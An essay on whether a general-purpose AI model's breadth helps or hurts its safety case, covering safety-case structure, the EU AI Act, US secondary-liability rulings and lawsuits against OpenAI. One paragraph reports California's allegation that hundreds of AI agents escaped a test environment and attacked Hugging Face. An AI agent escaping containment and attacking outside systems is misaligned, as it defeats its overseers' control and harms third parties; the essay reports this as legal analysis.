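# Whether a general-purpose AI model's breadth strengthens or weakens the case that it is safe

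## What generality means, and what a safety case has to show

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One such model can translate a letter, find a bug in a computer program and explain a tax form, and the company that trained it does not know in advance which of these a customer will want. People disagree about what this breadth means for safety. Some courts, companies and scholars treat it as a reason not to hold the maker responsible for any one harm. Regulators and safety engineers often treat it as a reason for more concern. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, think broad training can improve a model's behaviour.

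Some medical AI models only read chest X-rays. White, Demirer and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists*, tested one at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. It searches frontal chest X-rays for small implanted electronic devices that have no leads and identifies the type of any it finds, which the radiologist can use to judge how safe an MRI scan would be for the patient. A general-purpose chatbot will also comment on an uploaded chest X-ray, but it will help with unrelated tasks too, such as planning a holiday.

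### Ability, uses and reach

The chatbot is more general than the X-ray model in three ways that people tend to treat as one. It has greater breadth of ability, meaning that it can do more kinds of task well. It has a wider range of uses, meaning that its maker offers it for more purposes and people use it for more. It may also have greater reach, meaning that more people, firms and sectors depend on it.

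A system's breadth of ability and its reach can vary independently. A laboratory can train a model as capable as any chatbot and let only a dozen of its own researchers use it, giving the model very broad ability but almost no reach. Narrow software can also have enormous reach. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give the example of Aladdin, the trading system of the investment firm BlackRock, which managed 21.6 trillion US dollars in assets in 2020. Similarly, if every hospital in a large country bought the same X-ray model, millions of patients would depend on a program that could only read X-rays.

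Each kind of generality affects risk differently. Ability limits which harms a model can cause or help to cause. The range of uses affects which of those harms people are likely to encounter. Reach multiplies the damage from a fault, so a blind spot in the X-ray model harms more patients as more hospitals install it. How much money a system makes is a poor measure of all three. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as "general" if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. They note that by this measure, Aladdin and probably Google's advertising algorithms are much more general than language models.

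Range of uses is the hardest of the three to measure, because the count depends on how narrowly each use is defined. El-Mhamdi and colleagues take a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be labelled "social media", "translation", or predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Under labels as broad as "social media", the model seems to have many uses, but encryption and JSON serialisers (routines that turn data into text for another program to read) have more, because they appear in almost every kind of product. Under the narrowest label, the model has one use, because all it does is predict tokens. The X-ray model likewise has one use if finding implants on chest films counts as one, but several if screening before a scan, checking an unconscious patient and auditing old records are counted separately.

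El-Mhamdi and colleagues choose to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, roughly the functions in its programming interface, and concede that this is not fully rigorous. The method works badly for a chatbot, whose one text box accepts any request. An argument based on the number of a model's uses therefore depends on a figure that either side can choose. Testers can investigate whether the model can do a particular thing, such as recognise a pacemaker, without counting anything.

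### Models, systems and purposes

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between an AI model and an AI system. They propose that a model consists of an architecture and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5, which powered it in early 2023, is a model.

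Where a fault lies can depend on that line. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the output. In 2023, by contrast, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the collection and processing of personal data for training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

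A broad model can also be part of a narrow system. A hospital supplier might build the model behind a chatbot into a tool that only drafts discharge letters and blocks every other request. This greatly reduces the range of uses, but the model keeps all its abilities. How much that matters depends on how reliably the tool blocks other requests.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The firm that sells the X-ray tool is therefore a provider, the hospital that runs it is a deployer, and a patient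 who uploads an X-ray to a chatbot at home is neither.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents describe them. Those descriptions therefore count for more than what the provider's engineers privately had in mind. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the X-ray firm sells its tool to assist radiologists, a busy hospital that lets the tool clear patients for the scanner on its own is misusing it in a way the firm could have foreseen.

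The chatbot's intended purpose is much harder to state. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's account of draft guidance on the Act, regulators may treat high-risk uses of a general-purpose system as intended if the provider has not clearly excluded them, although foreseeable misuse does not in itself count as an intended purpose. A chatbot's intended purposes could therefore include reading X-rays even if its maker never mentioned them.

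### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", in the words of a standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that readers should assume the system is unsafe until the developer's arguments convince them otherwise. It adds that the case has to be about outcomes, so a developer can't just report that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests.

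*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part people most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Similarly, if the X-ray model finds 95% of implants in one hospital's archive, we can conclude little about how it will perform on patients elsewhere until somebody explains why they resemble the patients in the archive.

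For the X-ray model, the top claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for flagging implanted devices on frontal chest X-rays of adults before an MRI scan, at one named hospital, with a radiologist reading every film. Those conditions make up what engineers call the tool's operational design domain. The argument then works back from the harm. A patient comes to harm if a device goes unnoticed or gets the wrong label and the patient enters a scanner that the device cannot tolerate. The top claim therefore depends on several smaller ones:

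- The model finds and names devices accurately on films like this hospital's.
- When the model errs, somebody catches the error, or the error does little damage.
- The result reaches the scanning staff before the patient does.
- The hospital notices when conditions change, for instance when a new type of implant comes into use.

White and colleagues gathered evidence on much the same points at the Mayo Clinic: how accurately the model identified device types, how missed or misidentified devices affected safety, what infrastructure and workflow the model required, and what adapting it to real conditions involved. AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, also centers on tracing requirements back to hazards. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to software for treating sepsis.

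Some invented figures show how the pieces combine. Suppose that one patient in 100 has an implant of this kind, that the model misses 5% of implants, and that the radiologist, reading independently, misses 10% of the ones the model missed. The chance that a patient reaches the scanner with an unnoticed implant is then

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. If the radiologist instead takes the model's silence as settling the matter, the last factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to one in 2,000. The risk has grown tenfold and the model is exactly the same.

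Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the dilemma behind that last factor. Clinicians can take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the software adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the system under assurance now includes the clinician. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* similarly criticises methods that examine only the AI function. These methods help to show that the function is trustworthy but do not fully deal with how clinicians use it to reach a diagnosis.

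The same form is hard to apply to the chatbot, because its users determine its application and operating environment. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case is still possible, because the stated setting can be widespread release, with many users free to use the system in open-ended ways. Their example uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The example requires the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to stay below one in ten million. A successful case of this kind would be worth having, but it would not address the risk that the chatbot misreads an X-ray, because a misread X-ray does not kill 1,000 people. Lee and colleagues identify another difficulty. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, but developers discover much of what a large AI model can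 do only after training it, so they cannot begin with a complete list of hazards.

### Two opposite conclusions from breadth

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains. A system's risk category depends mainly on its use. A system is high-risk if it has a safety role in certain regulated products or is itself such a product, or if its intended use is on a list of sensitive ones, such as recruitment. Diagnostic imaging software, such as the X-ray tool, normally counts as high-risk because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The high-risk rules will apply to such products from 2 August 2028,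 and to stand-alone systems on the list from 2 December 2027. A separate chapter, in force since August 2025, covers general-purpose models. It places further duties on the most capable ones, such as the model inside the chatbot, because their abilities may create systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

Outside the statute, people draw opposite conclusions from a model's breadth. Some think it counts in the maker's favour. The maker of a tool with many uses, most of them harmless, did not build it for the harmful ones, and whoever chooses a harmful use should answer for it. Others think a broad model needs more evidence of safety than a narrow one, because nobody can list in advance what it will do or where, and a single flaw spreads to every product that contains the model.

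El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the demand for more caution with a medical analogy. They complain that the AI Act ended up restricting some specialised models more than those sold as general, and liken this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye. The analogy fits the X-ray example, because in Europe the specialised tool normally has to pass an outside assessment, while anyone can ask a chatbot about the same film without one. It is weaker as a judgement on general models as a whole. Medical rules keep general practitioners from doing eye surgery because they have not shown that they can do it, and this does not imply that they are more dangerous doctors overall.

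### Who answers for a harm, and whether the model is safe

The two conclusions are less opposed than they look, because one concerns who should answer for a harm and the other concerns how likely harm is. Suppose a patient uploads a chest X-ray to a chatbot, which calls a shadow harmless. The patient puts off seeing a doctor, and the shadow turns out to be a tumour. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses in which somebody might be responsible for this, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

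- Causal responsibility requires only that someone or something was a cause. The test they suggest is whether it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The chatbot's answer probably passes, and so does the patient's decision to wait.
- Role responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as any duty the provider had to test medical answers.
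- Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction.
- Moral responsibility covers authorship of what happened and exposure to blame for it.

A company can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. A court might find the provider not liable, perhaps because the patient ignored a clear warning, but the next patient who uploads an X-ray would be just as likely to get a wrong answer.

Product liability law separates whether a product is safe from whether a company is liable for it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. But the manufacturer of a defective product escapes liability if it proves that the state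 of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker of a component also escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. This defence might help the supplier of a general model if a customer built a bad radiology tool around it. A company can also be liable without direct proof that its product is dangerous, because courts must presume a defect when the company fails to disclose evidence that the directive requires it to hand over.

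Habli and colleagues also distinguish moral accountability from safety assurance, and find that AI complicates both. People are usually considered accountable for a decision only if they had enough control over it and understood it well enough. Software that interprets a patient's data reduces the clinician's control and understanding, and its developers do not fully meet these conditions either. Habli and colleagues argue that because blame is so hard to assign, patients and clinicians have a greater need for assurance that the system is safe.

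## The argument that makers of general tools do not answer for each misuse

American courts have spent more than a century working out when a seller is liable for what customers do with a product. The rules most favourable to makers of general tools come from copyright law, where copyright owners often sue the supplier because there are too many users to sue. Three Supreme Court decisions shaped those rules, in cases about a video recorder, file-sharing software and an internet connection.

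### The video recorder

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They argued that people who taped the studios' programmes from television were infringing copyright, and that Sony was liable because it marketed the machine. They sought damages, Sony's profits and an order against further sales, but nothing from the people doing the taping. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

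Both sides had surveyed several hundred owners and found that most mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and erasing it. Many copyright holders did not mind. Sport made up about 7% of what owners recorded, and representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object. Universal and Disney together accounted for well under 10% of television programming, so a win for them would also have affected the viewers and producers of the rest.

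The Copyright Act did not say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so the Court borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company that knowingly sells a part made especially for infringing a patent is liable, but the seller of a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses, is not. The rule is meant to keep patent monopolies within their limits. Without it, patent owners could stop the sale of anything that might help someone infringe, and would in effect own those products too. Quoting an older decision, the Court warned that holding sellers of such products liable "would block the wheels of commerce".

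The resulting test is whether a product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It is easy to pass, because the product only has to be capable of such uses. The Court did not say how many there must be, since time-shifting at home was enough by any standard, and it did not weigh the lawful uses against the unlawful ones. But it noted that Sony's only contact with Betamax users came at the moment of sale.

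### Inducement and file sharing

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. The software had lawful uses, but people used it for copyright infringement on an enormous scale. The companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing files and made more money the more people used the software. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducing infringement.

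*Grokster* limits how far a product's breadth protects its maker. Under the Betamax decision, a court may not infer that a company wants its customers to break the law merely because some of them will. But if the company's advertisements or business plans show that it does want this, the product's lawful uses do not shield it from liability. The Court also said that failing to take steps against infringement would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent. It left open how much lawful use a product needs for the Betamax rule to apply, and Post, Bridy and Sandefur, in *"Nice Questions" Unanswered*, describe the outcome as a deferred verdict on file sharing.

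### The internet connection

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal copying to internet addresses, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox responded with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber with 13 notices could lose service altogether. In that period, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox claimed that its system had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

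A jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award and rejected one of the two grounds for liability. It upheld the other, reasoning that it was enough for Cox to supply a service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

All nine justices voted to reverse that judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on 25 March. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. Under the majority's rule, a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way, and a copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

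- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as the file-sharing companies did with their marketing.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, at least formally, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

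The music companies' strongest argument was that Cox knew which accounts were involved. The majority replied that the Court had refused since 1911 to treat a seller's knowledge of unlawful use as intent. That refusal makes good practical sense, because any company with six million customers knows that some of them break the law. If that knowledge were enough, every large supplier would be liable, however it behaved.

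Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two routes. In her view, earlier decisions had left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting. Under those theories, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable without wanting anyone shot. Cox was not liable under this approach either, because a notice identified only an internet connection, and Cox could not tell which member of a household had copied the music or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password.

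She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without legal risk, to a customer who says a more scrupulous company has just cut him off for years of piracy.

Some scholars share her doubts about the majority's reasoning. Ochoa observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Under that test, knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accuse the majority in *Getting Online Copyright Right* of misdescribing precedent and distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

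### Applying the argument to AI

Lawyers soon connected the ruling with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. The law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the ruling could also affect generative AI services.

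Two other decisions that Sotomayor discusses extend the argument beyond copyright. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that social media platforms had not aided a terrorist attack by hosting and promoting ISIS content, since nobody had alleged that they gave that content special treatment. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels, though it had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it.

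Together these decisions give the maker of a general-purpose model a strong argument. The maker sells the same service to everybody, and nearly everybody uses it lawfully. It does not advertise harmful uses or give harmful users special help. It knows that some customers will do harm, but so does every large supplier. The person who chooses to do harm should therefore answer for it. Holding the maker liable for every misuse would also burden everyone who uses the product innocently, as a ban on the Betamax would have done.

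OpenAI has made a very similar argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University, which victims' families say ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. In a statement quoted in FOX 35's *ChatGPT lawsuit*, the company called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" and said that hundreds of millions of people use it legitimately every day. It added that the chatbot had given factual answers, based on information widely available in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. The point about legitimate use is close to the Betamax test, and the denial of encouragement responds to the kind of claim that succeeded in *Grokster*.

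### Where the comparison weakens

An internet provider carries data that other people created, while a language model composes its answers. The U.S. Supreme Court treated a similar difference as important in its Betamax opinion. Universal and Disney relied on *Kalem v. Harper Brothers*, a 1911 case in which the Court held a film producer liable for selling an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* for public showing. The Court replied that the producer had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine that could make copies. A chatbot that writes a plan for a crime resembles the film producer in this respect, though a user has to ask for it. OpenAI's point about public sources reduces the difference but does not remove it, because a model can select information and adapt it to one person's situation.

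A chatbot's provider also stays involved after the sale, because it processes each request on computers it controls and can refuse a request or close an account. The Betamax opinion describes older cases in which this kind of control mattered. Courts held dance halls liable when they hired bands that infringed copyright, but did not hold landlords liable when they only leased premises to an infringer for a fixed rent.

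A chatbot company can cut off a user's access to its product, whereas Sony could not disable a Betamax it had sold. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued the company, saying that he used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan violence. OpenAI had already suspended the account when it first learned of the situation.

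Cox could also close accounts, though, and that control did not make it liable. Cox and a chatbot company may differ more in what they can know. Cox received notices about connections that whole households shared. A chatbot company receives the full text of each conversation, usually from an account that belongs to one person. Staff who read a user's plans for a murder and did nothing would have the specific knowledge that Sotomayor found missing in *Cox*. It is less clear what the company knows when the text has only passed through its computers, or when an automatic filter has flagged it and nobody has looked. Under the majority's rule for copyright, even a careful reading by staff would not be enough to make the company liable.

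Some AI companies are closer to Sony's position. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download may have no further contact with the people who run it, and cannot take the model back.

A more basic limit is that all these decisions concern secondary liability, or liability for somebody else's wrong. When a patient uploads a chest X-ray to a chatbot and gets false reassurance, nobody has misused the chatbot. The argument about misuse does not help the provider here, because there is no infringer or gunman to blame instead.

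Copyright's rule also depends on intent, but most injury claims do not. In a negligence claim, a court considers whether the company took reasonable care against harm that it could foresee. In a product liability claim, it considers whether the product was defective, for instance because a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A manufacturer that sells a ladder with a weak rung cannot defend itself by listing the ladder's many uses. A wide range of uses may even make its position worse, because it can foresee more kinds of accident.

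The argument keeps some force in injury cases when the harm is a deliberate crime. A company can argue that it had no duty to control a stranger, or that the criminal's decision was the real cause. The outcome then depends more on what the company could have foreseen about that person than on how many lawful uses its product has for other people.

### The suits against OpenAI

American courts are now considering these questions in several cases. The shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her lawyers say that the student asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass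 shooting*). They also criticise the company for lacking stronger systems to detect escalating violent behaviour (Agraz, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*). In August, a survivor filed another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

These are claims about design. Almost everyone who asks when a building is busy means no harm, and a chatbot that refused to answer would be worse for them. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the conversation as a whole should have caused alarm, and that a reasonable system would have detected the danger.

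OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it mainly argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. These arguments concern foreseeability and duty, the central issues in negligence, and neither depends on ChatGPT having many uses. A maker of software for planning public events could argue the same. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow replies that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct. If the speech defence succeeds, it could protect a narrow chatbot as well as a broad one.

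State attorneys general have brought wider claims. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the grounds as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. None of these grounds requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted its customers to do harm. The Florida Attorney General also treats the variety of ChatGPT's effects as part of the accusation, listing harms that include deadly rampages, suicides, lost critical thinking and children's addiction.

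Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws, over what it calls harmful advice and a chatbot that is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The number of lawful uses hardly matters in cases about misleading customers. If a company tells parents that a product is safe for children, the court has to decide whether that was true.

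In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, mainly over an attack in which no customer took part. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The state is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers about its safeguards.

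California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight and deliberately left out safeguards. OpenAI cannot answer this by pointing to misuse by others, because it was running the models itself. The state also counts the models' breadth against the company, arguing that they can do so much that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection.

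Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's violence. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a wrongful death suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself to continue, but the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge was deciding whether to wait for parallel cases in state court.

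A 2025 ruling against another company, Character Technologies, dealt more directly with product liability. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarises the central allegation that personalised chatbot content contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide. The federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. It also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The court did not decide whether the app was defective, but its ruling suggests that plaintiffs will do better by challenging a missing safeguard than a particular sentence.

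### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's new product liability directive weakens the defence that a customer misused a general tool. It covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or the provider's servers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless or intended harm.

Foreseeable use under the directive includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. This probably covers a teenager who relies on a chatbot as a friend, but probably not someone who uses it to plan a massacre. It leaves open whether a provider can narrow the foreseeable uses by forbidding some of them.

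If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. A company that sells software with a security hole cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited it. While the product is under its control, the company also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply safety updates. A provider normally controls its online chatbot for as long as people use it.

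The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not treat information as a product, so a publisher is not liable under it for bad advice in an e-book. The text does not settle whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a defect in software or just bad information, so courts will have to decide. The case for calling it a defect is stronger, because the software produced the answer and a different design might have prevented it.

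### Why the defence is not evidence of safety

The American decisions establish that when a company sells a useful product to everyone on the same terms, and a customer deliberately uses it to commit a wrong, it is often fair to hold the customer liable and not the company. The product's breadth supports that conclusion because it gives the company an innocent reason for selling it. The argument for sparing the company is strongest when it did not encourage the wrong and could not tell who was committing it. The argument weakens as the company learns more about a particular user and can do more to stop him.

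None of this requires the product to be safe. In the gun case, the manufacturers won although the Court accepted that some of their guns were reaching criminals through illegal sales. In *Cox*, the music companies failed to prove intent, but the infringements had still happened. The Betamax decision did include findings that time-shifting was unlikely to do the studios more than minimal harm, but those findings rested on evidence about viewers and markets, not on the number of things that people could record.

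Lawful uses can grow while the harm stays the same. Suppose that a chatbot has one million conversations a day, and that 100 of them help someone to hurt another person. The company adds recipes, homework help and travel planning, and the daily total rises to 100 million, but 100 conversations still help someone to hurt another person. The company can now truthfully say that the harmful share has fallen from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

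Protection from liability can also affect how safe a product becomes. Sotomayor pointed out that Cox is now free to abandon its policy of responding to infringement notices, because it no longer risks liability by ignoring them. Strict liability for every misuse, on the other hand, could lead a chatbot company to refuse harmless medical or chemistry questions to avoid answering the rare dangerous one. Courts have to weigh those effects when they decide who should pay, but a safety case requires evidence about how often the product contributes to harm and how well its safeguards work. Cox's figure of 98% was such evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case without settling whether the figure was right.

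## The argument that risk belongs to the use and not to the model

Regulators who want to prevent harm from AI have to decide whether to examine the model or each product that contains it. Many companies and some scholars favour examining the products. They argue that a general-purpose model has no risk level of its own, because the danger depends on what somebody does with it. The same model can make up a bedtime story or rank job applicants, and a mistake matters far more in the second case. They conclude that regulators should assess each application and apply strict rules only to the dangerous ones.

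The European Commission tied risk to use in its first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this approach to product safety law, which bases its requirements on what a product is for. In the draft, a system's intended purpose affected whether it was high-risk, how accurate it had to be and what tests it needed. A tool for immigration decisions might need to be more accurate than one that recognises songs. For software that sorts CVs, it might be enough to check for bias against protected groups.

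Boine and Rolnick think this suited statistical software with one narrow job, but not GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020 without a particular purpose in mind.

### The industry's case

In 2022, EU lawmakers discussed adding general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. On 27 September, ten industry associations led by BSA, a business software trade group, published a joint letter opposing the idea. Their main objection was that the law's requirements would no longer match the risk (BSA, 2022). They said suppliers of low-risk AI would face retroactive duties that were "virtually impossible" to meet. They also expected the change to seriously damage open-source work in Europe and to slow innovation and the spread of AI there.

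Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) quotes the letter's argument that a French proposal would require open-source developers to comply at every phase of development, whether or not they put anything on the market.

The objection about risk is the most important in principle. A model that somebody might use for recruitment is not yet a recruitment tool. If its developer had to meet the standards for recruitment and every other sensitive use, customers who only wanted to summarise meetings would help pay for that. The developer would also have to test the model for purposes nobody had chosen yet.

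BusinessEurope (2022), a confederation of national business federations, made a similar case on 30 November. It said broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from systems that use such AI in high-risk areas. It asked for an impact assessment that would address how to divide responsibilities fairly along the supply chain.

Both groups had something to gain. BSA describes its members as leaders in AI and cloud computing. If the Act left out general-purpose AI, companies that supplied it would avoid the high-risk duties, which would fall on the customers who adapted it. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a policy brief from the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, warned that small firms would carry this burden while some of the world's biggest companies escaped responsibility. BusinessEurope's interest was more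 mixed because it represents businesses across the economy, many of which would buy models rather than make them. These buyers wanted access to the best systems, but they could also inherit the duties.

Despite the lobbying, the Act gained a separate chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's success. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), industry associations still argued that such rules did not fit a technology-neutral law. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, agrees that the Act's use of training compute to identify the riskiest models is a significant shift away from neutrality. In July 2025, BSA asked the Commission to keep intended purpose as the key factor in classifying systems. BSA's *EU* (2025) points out that many business programs support several uses without being general-purpose models, and it would indeed be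 odd to call a program high-risk merely because it does several things.

### What the model is not told

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar position by considering misuse. A criminal might ask a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is near and that she must open the attached file. The harm comes from the attachment, which the criminal adds later and the model never receives. The text contains nothing malicious, and a manager with a real deadline might ask for the same email. Making the model refuse all phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write emails at all, including many harmless ones.

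Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly need help with ordinary laboratory work, such as culturing cells, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

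They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. They say testers who attack a model should aim to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, since someone can always misuse the model. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that turned its own model into the best possible hacking tool might then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

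The essay makes an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. The patient falsely reassured about a chest X-ray is in that position, so the argument from missing context is a weak defense for the provider. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

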